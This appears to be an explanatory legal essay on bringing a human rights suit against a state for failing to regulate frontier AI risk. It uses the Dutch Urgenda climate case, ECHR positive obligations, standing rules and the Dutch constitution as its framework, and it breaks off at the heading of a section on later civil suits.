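# How plaintiffs could bring a human rights suit against a state for failing to act on AI risk

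## What a suit over state inaction needs, and the AI claim used as a test

In a human rights suit over state inaction, the claimants argue that a government or parliament has breached a fundamental right by failing to protect people from a danger when the law required it to act. The danger usually comes from someone else, such as a factory owner, a violent husband or the millions of people and firms that burn fuel.

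Climate change has made suits over state inaction familiar. *Let the courts decide?*, a report by Bookman, Doyle and colleagues for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, counts 3,096 climate cases of all kinds worldwide by June 2025, nearly two-thirds of them filed since 2015. Far fewer challenge a country's climate policy as a whole. *Separation of Powers* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on climate litigation, counts more than seventy up to May 2022. Urgenda, a Dutch civil suit resting partly on treaty rights, and Neubauer, a complaint to Germany's constitutional court, are among the best known. People who fear harm from advanced artificial intelligence could try the same routes. Whether a judge would examine their claim depends on rules of access to the courts, which differ a good deal between countries, and only partly on how dangerous AI is.

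### The test claim

Comparing the routes is easier if the claim stays the same throughout. The imagined suit, called the test claim from here on, runs as follows:

> An association and several named residents say their state knows frontier AI could cause mass loss of life, but it has no adequate binding controls. They ask for a declaration and for an order to adopt controls within 18 months, leaving the content of the controls to the state.

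Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A declaration is a court's formal finding, in this case that the lack of controls breaches the right to life. It does not by itself order the state to do anything. "Binding" excludes AI companies' voluntary safety promises.

The claim has both individual and association claimants because courts differ in which they admit more readily. It alleges knowledge because a state's responsibility for an omission usually depends on what its officials knew or should have known. The word "adequate" is probably its main weakness. A climate claimant can ask why a government has not cut emissions by a given percentage by a given year. AI risk has no such agreed figure, so the claimants would need some other measurable standard by which a court could judge the state's conduct. This could be a target, limit or procedure, provided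 it is fixed in law or widely agreed.

### Why inaction is harder to challenge than action

When a minister signs a permit or a police officer shoots a suspect, the claimants can identify what was done, when and by whom. A judge can ask whether the law allowed it and, if it did not, annul the permit or award compensation. When the claim is that the state failed to act, the judge must first find a duty to act, then work out what a state that met the duty would have done, and then decide whether the shortfall is serious enough to be unlawful. Several quite different policies might each have met the duty, so it is hard to condemn the state for lacking any particular one.

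The law also demands less of a state that fails to protect people than of one that harms them. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) protects life, and it lets state agents use lethal force only where this is "absolutely necessary". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of case law by the Court's registry that does not bind the judges, contrasts this test with the looser one for omissions. In *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), about an officer's death during a planned police operation, the Court asked only whether the authorities had done what could reasonably be expected of them. The duty to protect must not put an impossible or disproportionate burden on officials, who have to set priorities with limited resources and cannot predict how people will behave.

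Causation is a further difficulty. In the test claim, a company would build the AI system and an accident or a criminal might then trigger the harm, so the state would not directly cause any deaths. According to the Council of Europe's *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, part of a handbook on AI and human rights (the ESC is the European Social Charter, a related treaty), a state is responsible if it failed to take reasonably available measures with a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. This standard helps the claimants, who would not have to prove that better rules would certainly have prevented the deaths. But it is worded for harm that has already happened, and the test claim concerns deaths that have not.

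### Positive obligations

An omission is unlawful only if somebody had a duty to act. In human rights law, a state's duty to take steps to protect a right, beyond refraining from violating it, is called a positive obligation. The first sentence of Article 2 reads "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law", and the European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court) has drawn two duties from it. The state must have a framework of rules that protects life. It must also take practical preventive measures when a particular danger calls for them, for instance by guarding a threatened witness.

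These duties apply to any activity, public or private, in which life may be at stake. The guide from the European Court of Human Rights' registry lists hospitals, industrial disasters, trains and building sites among the settings where judges have applied them. Firearms are a closer parallel to AI. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), a case about a school shooting, the Court reasoned that guns carry a high inherent risk to life, so the state had to set up safeguards and apply them rigorously. The Court can examine a complaint even if no one has died, and it has done so for people who were under serious threat but had not yet been harmed.

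Where the danger is another person's crime, the duty to take practical measures arises if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to one or more identified individuals. The residents in the test claim would struggle to meet this requirement because they fear a catastrophe that could strike anybody. The Court has in some settings accepted a duty to protect society at large, for example from convicts on prison leave, but the claimants would do better to rely on the duty to have a framework of rules, since binding controls on AI are such a framework. They could also use *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), a domestic violence case. The Court there treated the duty to take practical measures as one of means, so a state does not breach it merely because sensible precautions fail, but it also held that judges must check whether the authorities assessed the risk properly.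 A government that had never seriously studied the dangers of frontier AI would be open to challenge on that point.

Stoyanova's *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* reduces the analysis of state inaction to state knowledge, causation and reasonableness. For AI, knowledge may be the easiest to show, because governments have put their own warnings on record. Reasonableness is harder to show because a state can answer that it is still learning which controls work.

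The Council of Europe's handbook already applies states' positive obligations to harm caused by AI companies. The ECHR does not bind a business that performs no public function, so a person harmed by one must complain against the state for failing to regulate it. According to the handbook, states' duties include regulating and overseeing AI systems effectively throughout their life, and informing the public about dangerous activities, even where the risk has not yet materialised. States have a wide margin of appreciation, the freedom to choose how they meet their duties, but it could narrow considerably where AI systems pose serious risks to human rights. This all helps the claimants. However, the handbook's own examples are algorithmic bias and opaque decision-making, so the claimants would have to argue for themselves that the same duties extend to mass loss of life.

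### Five questions for every route

A good argument about positive obligations achieves little if no court will take the case. Plaintiffs must answer five questions whichever route to court they take, and the cases discussed later matter here for the answers they provide.

1. *Who may sue?* Standing is a person's or association's entitlement to bring a particular claim. The US judge Antonin Scalia put the issue as "What's it to you?", a line that opens *Standing* (2025), another chapter of the Cambridge handbook. US federal courts require a concrete injury to the claimant in particular, while many other systems let any interested party challenge a law. The residents in the test claim face the same danger as all their neighbours, and a strict court may treat an injury to everyone as an injury to no one.

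2. *Which act or omission can claimants challenge?* Some courts review only decisions, so the claimants must first ask a minister to regulate AI and then contest the refusal or the silence. Others will examine a legislative omission, which is the failure of a legislature to pass a law, or an adequate law, that a higher norm requires.

3. *Which norm may the court apply?* The right to life can stand in a constitution, in a treaty or in both, and a judge may have power to apply one of them and not the other. A statute on AI, or the general duty of care in civil law, might serve instead.

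4. *Is the matter left to politics?* A government facing the test claim would reply that weighing the benefits of AI against its dangers is a task for voters and parliament. Some judges would agree and decline to rule.

5. *What may the court order?* One court can only declare a breach or annul a decision, while another can tell the state to reach a stated goal by a stated date. The test claim asks for an order of the second sort, and a court that lacks this power could grant the declaration at most.

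*Separation of Powers* identifies four points at which a court's view of what belongs to politics can stop a claim: when judges decide whether they can hear it, whether a right or duty exists, whether the state has breached it, and what the state must do. The chapter also contrasts two views of the judge's role. On the functional view, each branch keeps to its own work, and policy belongs to parliament. On the relational view, the branches share functions and check one another, so judges may prompt a government to act when it neglects its constitutional tasks. Claimants can use even the functional view, which seems to favour the government, by arguing that the courts' work is to apply the law and that the right to life is part of the law.

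The form of the order can weaken the political objection. Judges find it easier to justify a procedural order, such as one to redo an impact assessment or draw up a new plan, than a substantive order that requires a particular outcome. In climate cases, courts that require an outcome tend to let the state choose how to achieve it. The test claim likewise lets the state decide what the controls contain. Its demand is still substantive, because a state that studied the question for 18 months and then adopted no controls would violate the order.

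### How a treaty reaches a national judge

Much of the law on positive obligations comes from the ECHR, and a national judge cannot always apply a treaty. *European Convention on Human Rights and national constitutions* (Katrougalos, 2023), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, describes two traditional arrangements. In monist states, a treaty forms part of national law without a further statute. A claimant can rely on a provision in court if it is clear enough for a judge to apply as it stands, a quality called direct effect. The constitutions of the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal, among others, provide for this. In dualist states, which include the United Kingdom, Ireland, Norway and Sweden, a treaty binds the state internationally, but claimants cannot invoke it before national judges until a statute or other national law incorporates it. The United Kingdom incorporated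 parts of the ECHR through the Human Rights Act 1998, so British claimants depend on the wording of that Act, including any limits it sets on the courts.

Katrougalos adds that the pure types largely belong to the last century and that most states now mix them. A treaty's rank in domestic law can matter more than the state's type, because claimants who fault parliament itself for passing no AI law need a norm that binds parliament. In France, Poland and Greece, treaties rank above ordinary statutes but below the constitution, while Austria gives the ECHR constitutional status.

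Neither arrangement releases the state from the treaty. A government cannot use its own law, or even its constitution, to excuse a breach. If national judges cannot apply the ECHR, the claimants can still complain to the Strasbourg Court once they have used the other legal remedies open to them, a requirement called exhaustion of remedies.

Direct effect is open to a political objection, however. National judges themselves decide which treaty provisions have it. As *Separation of Powers* points out, parliament has less control over treaties than over its own statutes, and a ruling that rests mainly on a treaty can seem to bypass the elected legislature. An AI claim based on the ECHR alone would be fully exposed to that objection, because the Convention predates the technology by decades and does not mention it.

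### Civil, administrative and constitutional courts

Civil courts settle disputes over contracts, property and injuries. Claimants can sue the state there much as they would a company, arguing that its inaction is a tort, a civil wrong for which the law gives a remedy. Some countries allow a collective action, in which an association sues in its own name to protect the similar interests of many people. Civil judges are used to ordering a defendant to do something or to stop, which suits the second half of the test claim.

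In administrative review, a judge examines whether an act, plan, refusal or failure to act by a minister or agency is lawful. France has separate courts for this, while in Ireland and the United Kingdom the ordinary courts do it and call it judicial review. The judge usually applies legislation, so claimants will have difficulty if parliament has passed none on AI.

Constitutional courts decide whether laws, and often other public acts, comply with the constitution. In some countries, a person who claims that a public authority has violated their constitutional rights can file a constitutional complaint with such a court, though normally only after exhausting other remedies. Judges' powers over statutes vary sharply, even between neighbouring countries. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an act of parliament, while Dutch judges may not review whether one complies with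 the Dutch constitution.

Lawyers would therefore have to draft the test claim differently for each kind of court. In a civil court, they would argue that the state is wrongfully exposing the residents to danger. In an administrative court, they would more likely challenge a minister's refusal to issue binding rules for AI developers, and attach the refusal letter. In a constitutional court, they would challenge parliament, arguing that the right to life requires a statute it has not passed.

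## The Netherlands: the Urgenda suit in tort and treaty rights

Urgenda is a Dutch foundation that develops plans to prevent climate change. In 2013 it sued the Dutch state in an ordinary civil court, the District Court of The Hague. It asked the court to order the state to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by 40 per cent, or at least 25 per cent, from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government was then working towards 20 per cent, a target for the European Union as a whole. In 2015 the District Court ordered a cut of 25 per cent. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2018, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) made it final.

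The order stayed the same on appeal, but its legal basis changed. The District Court relied on the duty of care in Dutch civil law, while the higher courts relied on Article 2 ECHR and on Article 8, which protects private and family life. AI claimants would probably plead both grounds, as Urgenda did, and would face different difficulties with each.

### How the claim reached a civil judge

Dutch law has no special procedure for suits over state inaction. Urgenda combined four general rules, and AI claimants would need the same four.

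The Dutch constitution gives the civil courts jurisdiction over every claim. The Supreme Court explained that this is so they can always protect someone whom no other court protects. Dutch administrative courts mostly hear appeals against individual decisions, such as a permit or a fine, so a complaint that ministers and parliament have together done too little about a danger falls to the civil courts.

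Article 3:305a of the Civil Code allowed Urgenda to bring a collective action for the present residents of the Netherlands. The state objected that Articles 2 and 8 ECHR give rights to individuals and that an organisation cannot bundle those rights. The Supreme Court held that the residents' interests were similar enough to bundle and that a single suit protected them efficiently. It drew some support from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives interest groups access to the courts in environmental cases. AI claimants have no such treaty, but they could still use the court's other argument, which rests on Article 13 ECHR, the right to an effective remedy for a breach of any Convention right. They would also have to satisfy the stricter rules on collective actions that have applied since 2020.

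The claimants must then show an unlawful act under Article 6:162 of the Civil Code. A person, including the state as a legal person, acts unlawfully by infringing someone's right, breaching a statutory duty, or failing to take the care towards others that unwritten law requires. Article 6:163 adds that the broken rule must be meant to protect the claimant against the loss in question. The state invoked this condition against Urgenda. According to the Supreme Court's summary of the 2018 ruling, the Court of Appeal answered that Urgenda sought an order, not damages, and that Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights were meant to protect the people it represented. AI claimants who ask only for a declaration and an order would likewise not have to prove a loss that has not happened.

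Finally, Article 3:296 lets a judge order anyone who has a legal duty to perform it, unless a statute or the nature of the duty creates an exception. The Supreme Court called this power a fundamental rule of constitutional democracy that applies to the government as it does to anyone else. The state's best hope in Urgenda was to argue that the exception applied because the duty was political in nature.

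### Articles 93, 94 and 120 of the constitution

Article 120 of the Dutch constitution bars judges from testing Acts of Parliament against the constitution, a rule that dates from 1848. The government's explanatory memorandum to a proposed amendment, *Wijziging van de Grondwet ter invoering van de rechterlijke bevoegdheid* (2025), recounts the original dispute over it. Donker Curtius, the minister who designed the ban, wanted to protect statutes from attack by the executive, the judges and local authorities. The statesman Johan Rudolph Thorbecke replied that a citizen with a constitutional grievance would be left as if at a closed door.

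In 1953, as European cooperation grew, Parliament amended the constitution so that treaties would override conflicting Dutch legislation. In 1956 it limited this rule to treaty provisions that are "binding on all persons", because it did not want judges to carry out treaty obligations addressed only to governments and legislatures. Under today's Article 93, such provisions become binding after publication, and under Article 94 judges must not apply a statute that conflicts with them.

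Under the three articles, a Dutch judge must set aside an Act of Parliament that violates the right to privacy in the ECHR, but may not set it aside for violating the right to privacy in the Dutch constitution. Claimants who want to challenge parliament therefore rely on treaties. In Urgenda, the Supreme Court concluded from Articles 93 and 94 that Dutch judges must apply the ECHR and interpret it as the Strasbourg Court does. This partly answers the complaint that judges use treaties to bypass the legislature, since the Dutch legislature itself told them to apply treaties.

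If parliament passed a weak AI statute, Article 120 would bar claimants from challenging it under the constitution. The Supreme Court extended that ban to unwritten principles of law in 1989, so claimants would have to rely on a treaty or EU law. If parliament passed no statute, Article 120 would not directly apply. It would still have some influence, because the Supreme Court has long cited the relationship between judges and parliament as a reason for restraint in cases the ban does not directly cover.

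#### Which treaty provisions count

The Supreme Court set out its test for direct effect in a 2014 case about smoking. The government had exempted small cafés without staff from the national smoking ban. An association of non-smokers relied on a World Health Organization treaty that obliges states to take effective measures against tobacco smoke in indoor public places. The state argued that the provision could not have direct effect because it left the choice of measures to governments.

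The judges first ask whether the treaty's text or drafting history shows that its parties did not intend direct effect. If neither does, direct effect depends on whether the provision is unconditional and precise enough for a national judge to apply as law. A provision can qualify even if it lets the state choose its methods, as long as the result the state must achieve is clear. The tobacco provision met this test, so the judges held the exemption for small cafés invalid.

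Articles 2 and 8 ECHR have direct effect in the Netherlands, so the AI claimants would not need to argue over this test. It matters more for future treaties on AI. A treaty obligation to manage AI risks responsibly would very likely fail the test, because a judge could not determine what result it required. If a treaty instead prohibited releasing a model before an independent safety test, that rule could pass, and Dutch claimants could then enforce it without waiting for parliament to legislate.

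### 2015: the duty of care

The District Court first rejected most of the sources of legal duty that Urgenda had offered. It found that the constitution's article on the environment, the climate treaties and EU climate law created no enforceable duty towards the foundation. It also held that Urgenda could not rely directly on the ECHR. Under Article 34, an applicant to the Strasbourg Court must be a victim, meaning someone personally affected by the violation, and a foundation has no life or family life of its own.

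That left the unwritten duty of care, for which the judges turned to a 1965 case known as *Kelderluik* ("cellar hatch"). A delivery man had left a hatch open in an Amsterdam café, and a customer fell through it. The Supreme Court considered how likely people were to be inattentive, how likely this was to lead to an accident, how serious the injuries could be and how much trouble precautions would have taken. Dutch judges have since used these factors to decide whether somebody who creates a danger has been careless.

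The District Court applied the same reasoning to a national government. It found that climate change could have very severe effects and was quite likely to become dangerous without further cuts. The state had not argued that a reduction of 25 to 40 per cent would burden it unduly. The climate treaties did not bind the state towards Urgenda, but the judges used them to help decide how much care the state owed, because a court may assume that the state means to keep its international promises. The court concluded that a cut of less than 25 per cent would be careless. It declined to order more than 25 per cent because the state was entitled to some discretion.

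This argument is attractive for the test claim because it doesn't require victims in the sense of the ECHR and relies on factors judges know well. Two of those factors, the severity of the harm and the ease of precautions, would let claimants argue that even an unlikely catastrophe calls for action if sensible safeguards are cheap. The state would certainly contest the cost of those safeguards, though it did not contest the cost of cutting emissions.

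A bigger problem is that *Kelderluik* concerns a person who creates a danger. Urgenda could point to emissions from Dutch soil, over which the state has authority. The leading developers of frontier AI are American and Chinese, and the Dutch government controls none of them. It has more influence over hardware, because it licenses some exports by the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced AI chips. A duty of care might attach more easily to those licences than to AI development in general, but a suit based on them would be narrower than the test claim.

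Higher courts have not settled how broadly the 2015 reasoning applies. The Court of Appeal upheld the order on different grounds, and the Supreme Court reviewed only the Court of Appeal's decision.

### 2018 and 2019: the rights of residents

The Court of Appeal thought that the District Court had misused Article 34 ECHR, which determines who may complain to the Strasbourg Court. Dutch law determines who may sue in a Dutch court. Residents of the Netherlands can rely on Articles 2 and 8 before Dutch judges, and Article 3:305a lets a foundation do so on their behalf. The Supreme Court agreed, reasoning that Urgenda represented people who could be victims of the threatened violation, even though it could not be a victim itself.

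Standing is probably the most useful part of the case for anyone who wants to sue over AI, because an association can bring a human rights claim to a Dutch court that it could not bring to the European Court of Human Rights in its own name. Urgenda also did not have to represent people not yet born. The Court of Appeal found it plausible that people alive today, especially the young, would suffer from climate change in their lifetimes, and the state did not dispute that Urgenda could represent them. Claimants who fear an AI catastrophe within years or a few decades could also represent only people alive today.

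#### "Real and immediate risk"

The Dutch government argued that climate change was too general a danger to count as a "real and immediate risk", the condition for a duty to take preventive measures. It also argued that climate change had causes and effects all over the world, and that the ECHR does not protect the environment as such.

The Supreme Court read "real and immediate risk" broadly. The risk must be genuine and must directly threaten the people concerned, but the harm need not come soon. The judges cited Strasbourg rulings on long-standing or distant dangers. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, the authorities had known for years that gas at a landfill site might explode. In *Taşkın v. Turkey*, a case under Article 8, pollution might have appeared only after twenty to fifty years.

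The judges added that Articles 2 and 8 can protect the population as a whole as well as specific persons, and that the duty to prevent a danger can apply without certainty that it will materialise, as long as there is a "sufficiently genuine possibility" of harm. They regarded this as consistent with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction. Once such a risk exists, the state must act, though it may choose between suitable measures.

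On this reading, the residents in the test claim would not have to show that a catastrophe was close or that it threatened them more than their neighbours. They would still have to say what kind of danger frontier AI is, because the Supreme Court relied on cases about hazardous industry and natural disasters, in which whole communities were at risk, and did not apply the requirement of identified victims from the crime cases. The residents should therefore present frontier AI development as a hazardous activity, comparable to running a chemical plant. The state would reply that many of the feared disasters, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, are crimes that somebody else would have to commit.

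Plaintiffs could find it even harder to show that the risk is "genuine". The Supreme Court recorded that the state accepted the findings of climate science, acknowledged the urgent need for action and agreed that it had to contribute. The state disputed only that the ECHR obliged it to act and that the obligation amounted to 25 per cent. The Dutch courts therefore never had to decide, against serious opposition from the state, whether dangerous climate change was a real possibility. In a suit over AI, the question of whether the danger is real could take up most of the trial.

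Critics also doubt that Strasbourg law supported the 2019 reading as clearly as the Supreme Court believed. The Strasbourg Court had not yet decided a climate case, and none of the judgments the Supreme Court cited concerned a worldwide danger. The Supreme Court could have asked the Strasbourg Court for an advisory opinion, but it found the answer sufficiently clear, and both parties wanted a ruling before the end of the year. The Strasbourg Court has since ruled on climate change, and Dutch judges must follow its interpretation, so they would begin with that case law today.

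#### "Its part" of a worldwide problem

The Netherlands produces a small share of the world's emissions, and the state argued that a further Dutch cut would make no measurable difference to the global temperature. Nearly every country could excuse itself on the same ground. The Supreme Court answered that each country must do "its part". It relied on the United Nations climate convention, which requires every party to take measures according to its responsibility and means, and on the principle that states must not cause one another harm.

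The judges also gave a physical reason why no reduction is negligible. The world can emit only a limited further amount of greenhouse gas before warming passes a given level, and each tonne that a country avoids emitting leaves more of that amount unused.

This argument does not transfer well to AI. If the danger comes from a single system that escapes control in California, a Dutch ban on training such systems would not reduce it. The claimants would do better to argue from harm that Dutch rules can affect, for example by controlling which models companies may offer in the Netherlands or how hospitals and grid operators use them. They could also ask the state to press for international rules, but a duty to negotiate is weaker than the binding controls they seek in the test claim.

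The Court of Appeal's answer to another objection would help plaintiffs more. The state had warned that strict Dutch rules would drive companies to countries with laxer ones. The court rejected this because the state had produced no evidence for it. The warning may be more plausible for AI companies, which can move people and computing work across borders fairly easily, but a government would still have to provide evidence.

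### How a range became an order

The Supreme Court accepted that how much a state must do is in principle a question for politics, but it said that judges can still find a breach if the state does nothing or falls below the clear lower limit of its fair share. Because Article 13 ECHR guarantees an effective remedy, judges must look for objective grounds on which to base a concrete standard. They may also ask whether the state has acted with due diligence and properly explained its policy. But they must exercise restraint, particularly when the standard comes from rules that do not bind the state, and they may find a legal obligation to take measures only in clear-cut cases.

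The standard in Urgenda came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In a scenario that offered a good chance of limiting warming to 2°C, developed countries as a group would emit 25 to 40 per cent less in 2020 than in 1990. The state correctly pointed out that this range was not legally binding.

The Supreme Court gave the range legal force through the Strasbourg Court's "common ground" method. Under this method, judges interpret the ECHR in the light of standards that states widely share, even when those standards are not binding. Climate conferences had repeatedly referred to the range from 2007 to 2015. EU institutions had described a 30 per cent cut as scientifically necessary, although the EU committed to only 20 per cent when other countries did not make comparable promises. The Supreme Court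 found a high degree of international agreement that developed countries needed to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent.

The state replied that the range applied to developed countries as a group, not to each country. The judges found no reason for the Netherlands to do less than the group as a whole. Its emissions per person were high, and the EU had given it one of the larger national reduction targets.

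The government's own record also counted against it. Until 2011 it had aimed for a 30 per cent cut. In 2009 a minister had told parliament that a reduction of 25 to 40 per cent was needed to keep the 2°C goal credible. After lowering its ambition, the government said it would make up the difference later, with cuts of 49 per cent by 2030 and 95 per cent by 2050. At the Court of Appeal's request, it calculated that its own path implied a cut of 28 per cent by 2020. It never explained convincingly why a slower start would be safe, although delay would use up more of the remaining emissions budget. When the Court of Appeal ruled, the expected cut for 2020 was 23 per cent, with a margin of uncertainty from 19 to 27. The court considered that margin unacceptable given the size of the danger.

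The courts ordered a 25 per cent cut in emissions because that was the bottom of the range, which let them say they were enforcing a minimum. A claimant who wanted 30 per cent would have been asking them to choose between policies.

AI has no agreed minimum of this kind, but some of the reasoning could work without one. Against a state with no policy at all, claimants could cite the Supreme Court's statement that doing nothing would be a breach. Against a state with some policy, they could rely on the duty to explain and demand the studies behind ministers' view that existing rules suffice. Their case would be much stronger if the government had abandoned an earlier target without giving reasons.

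### What a Dutch judge may order

The Supreme Court had held in earlier cases that judges may not order the state to legislate. The government argued that the order in Urgenda broke this rule, because many ways of cutting emissions require new laws.

The Supreme Court considered two reasons for the rule against ordering the state to legislate. First, judges should stay out of the political decision whether a law with a particular content is desirable. Second, a civil judgment binds only the parties, whereas a law applies to everybody, so an order to pass one would indirectly bind people who had no chance to be heard. Because both reasons concern the content of the law, the Court confined the prohibition to orders to create legislation with a specific content.

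Judges remain free to do several other things:

- They can refuse to apply a statute to a claimant if it conflicts with a binding treaty provision.
- They can declare that the state is acting unlawfully by failing to enact legislation, even legislation with a particular content.
- They can order the state to take measures that achieve a stated goal, and leave it to decide which measures and which laws it needs.

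The order in Urgenda set a result and let the state choose how to reach it. The state could close coal plants, tax fuel, pay farmers to keep fewer cattle or do something else, as long as emissions fell by a quarter.

The test claim comes close to what the rule prohibits. It leaves the content of the controls to the state, as the rule requires, but it asks for binding controls, and a government can hardly bind AI companies without some form of legislation. In Urgenda, the Court of Appeal noted that the state had not shown that new laws were the only way to comply, but that answer would not be available here. The claimants could argue that the prohibition covers only orders for laws with specific content, and the wording of the 2019 judgment supports them. The state would argue that "binding controls on frontier AI" is already specific content, and that the order would affect companies that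 were not parties to the case.

A safer draft would name a goal, such as ensuring that nobody can offer a frontier model in the Netherlands without an independent assessment of catastrophic risks, though this might still sound like a demand for a particular law. A more abstract goal, such as keeping the risk of mass death "acceptably low", would respect parliament's freedom, but nobody could tell when the state had complied. The percentage in Urgenda avoided both problems because a judge could measure the outcome and leave the method to the state.

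### The criticism

Many commentators welcomed Urgenda, but some constitutional lawyers have objected, mainly because the courts replaced a target that the government had set with broad support in parliament.

Some critics object to the choice of 25 per cent. The figure came from a table in a report of nearly 3,000 pages. One of the report's contributors said that the table was an estimate the scientists thought too weakly supported to put among the main findings, and that a range of 10 to 80 per cent would have been better science. Other minimum targets were also possible. The United Kingdom first chose 26 per cent for 2020, then raised it to 34. Critics also ask how an expected cut of 23 per cent can violate the right to life when a cut of 25 per cent does not.

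Besides the table, the Supreme Court relied on the fact that governments, including the Dutch one, had adopted the range and repeated it for years, and on the state's failure to justify a smaller cut. It also reasoned that uncertainty about safe levels of warming was an argument for larger cuts. These grounds fairly answer the charge that the judges invented a number, but they do less to show that a cut below that number violates a human right. Any figure would look arbitrary at the margin, as speed limits do, but legislators usually set such limits, rather than courts.

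Critics also object to the Supreme Court's description of the case as an exceptional situation. Constitutional lawyers are wary of such language because governments have often used emergencies to change the ordinary balance of power. Critics add that the judgment's account of judicial powers does not depend on the emergency, so if judges may order the state to reach a climate goal, they may issue similar orders in other fields.

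The passage can be read more narrowly. The Supreme Court justified the word "exceptional" by listing features of the case: a grave threat, agreement that action was urgent, a widely accepted minimum and a policy that clearly fell short of it. On this reading, the case was exceptional because so little was in dispute, and the judges claimed no emergency powers. The scale of the danger would therefore not be enough to make an AI case another exception, because the claimants would lack an agreed minimum.

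The most awkward criticism of the Urgenda ruling comes from a later air pollution case, in which the Court of Appeal of The Hague, which had ruled for Urgenda, rejected a claim based on the same articles of the ECHR. The claimants wanted the state to comply with the World Health Organization's standards for clean air. Dirty air causes thousands of early deaths in the Netherlands, and the medical evidence behind the standards is strong. The judges refused because the ECHR leaves states some discretion, the Netherlands met the minimum standards in an EU directive, and its policy was already moving towards stricter ones. The government could have made similar points about emissions, and it is hard to see why people should receive less protection from a present danger to life than from a future one.

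The air pollution ruling may be a better guide to an AI case than Urgenda. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A Dutch government could say that it complies with EU law, that the rules are getting stricter and that any further measures are for politicians to decide. In Urgenda, the state's reliance on EU targets failed partly because EU environmental law lets member states go further than the common minimum. The AI Act is meant to create uniform rules for the European market and leaves much less room for national additions. The state could therefore argue that the order sought would force it to break EU law, a defence it did not have in Urgenda.

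The critics' broader objection is that a civil court hears a claimant who speaks for one public interest, while nobody represents patients, schools or defence, which compete for the same budget. The government lowered its climate target in 2011, during the eurozone debt crisis, when it was cutting spending in many areas. The Supreme Court replied that politicians have wide discretion but must stay within the law, which includes the ECHR. That is correct, but it does not settle how precise a limit judges can draw from a right as general as the right to life. Controls on AI might cost the treasury less than the energy transition does, but they would still involve a choice between safety and, for instance, faster medical research. The companies and patients on the other side of that choice would also be unrepresented in court.

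### Would the proposed amendment of Article 120 help?

In July 2025 the Dutch government opened a draft amendment of Article 120 for public consultation. It would let any judge test Acts of Parliament against a fixed list of fundamental rights in the constitution. The government had told parliament in an earlier letter, *Kamerbrief over contourennota constitutionele toetsing* (2025), that it would propose a constitutional court separately. The Raad voor de rechtspraak, the national council for the judiciary, supported the fixed list in its advice on the draft because it gives everyone the most clarity.

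The pressure for change came largely from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. The scandal weakened the old argument that parliament itself protects citizens well enough from bad laws.

Article 120 has not changed. An amendment must pass parliament twice, with a lower house election in between, and needs a two-thirds majority the second time. The draft was still open for comment in the summer of 2025, so the house elected that October could at most deal with the first round. Unless another election comes early, any change is years away. An attempt that began in 2002 ended in 2018 because parliament had not completed the second round in time.

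Even if the amendment were adopted, it would do little for the test claim. The Dutch constitution contains no general right to life. The closest right on the list is Article 11, on the inviolability of the body, which chiefly protects people against interference such as a forced medical procedure or a search. The constitution's duties to protect public health and keep the country habitable would suit the claimants better, but the draft leaves out such social rights. According to the explanatory memorandum, social rights require an effort by the state without fixing how much, so judges would have to make political decisions to apply them. A government would make nearly the same argument against the test claim.

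The amendment's remedy would not suit a claim about failure to act either. The amendment concerns statutes already in force, and a judge who found a violation would not apply the statute. That would help people harmed by a law, but not people who complain that parliament has failed to pass one. AI claimants in the Netherlands would still depend on the ECHR, and the draft does not change their right to invoke it.

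### The test claim before a Dutch judge

Who may sue is the easiest of the five questions. An association that meets the current conditions for collective action could represent all residents, and Urgenda established that such an association may rely on residents' rights under the ECHR. It helps that all residents face the same danger, which makes their interests similar. The named residents can invoke Articles 2 and 8 themselves, though they may add little to the association's case.

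The claimants could challenge the omission directly, without first asking a minister for rules and waiting for a refusal, because a civil judge can examine the state's conduct as a whole, including its failure to legislate. Writing to the government beforehand would still be sensible, since a reply that gave no reasons would be useful evidence under the duty to explain.

Plaintiffs should plead Articles 2 and 8 ECHR as their main ground and the duty of care in the alternative. The constitution itself would not help them. The Supreme Court's 2019 reading of "real and immediate risk" could cover a danger that is uncertain, distant and common to the whole population, but the judges would need proof that the danger is genuine. In Urgenda, the Dutch state conceded the danger of climate change and disputed only the law and the size of the emissions cut. It has strong reason not to concede the danger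 of AI. General statements by ministers that AI carries serious risks would fall well short of such a concession unless the ministers also accepted that existing measures were inadequate.

The objection that AI policy is a matter for politicians would probably not prevent a hearing. Dutch judges do not refuse to hear a case merely because it concerns policy, and the Supreme Court held that they must decide whether the government and parliament have stayed within the law. The objection would matter again on the merits, because judges must show restraint except in clear-cut cases. Claimants would find that condition hard to meet, since it does not seem clear-cut which controls are "adequate" for a technology about which experts and governments disagree. They would have a much better chance against a government that had no controls and had studied nothing than against one that could cite the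 AI Act and a working regulator.

The most realistic remedy is a declaration that the state's failure to legislate is unlawful. Judges may grant one, and it avoids the dispute over orders to pass a law. An order to adopt controls within 18 months would face that dispute, and the state could also object that the deadline is too short. In Urgenda, the state had five and a half years to comply with the District Court's order and still complained on appeal that time was short. The ECHR does not require the impossible, so a judge might allow longer or order only a reasoned plan.

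The length of litigation is another problem for the claimants. Urgenda's case took about six years from writ to final judgment, and the Supreme Court relied on the facts that the Court of Appeal had established. Climate science changed slowly enough for those facts to remain accurate. Evidence about what frontier AI can do might be badly out of date before the first appeal ended, so the claimants would need to base their case on the state's continuing failure to assess the danger rather than on the abilities of any particular model.

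## Civil suits after Urgenda: Bonaire, Belgium, Italy and Sweden

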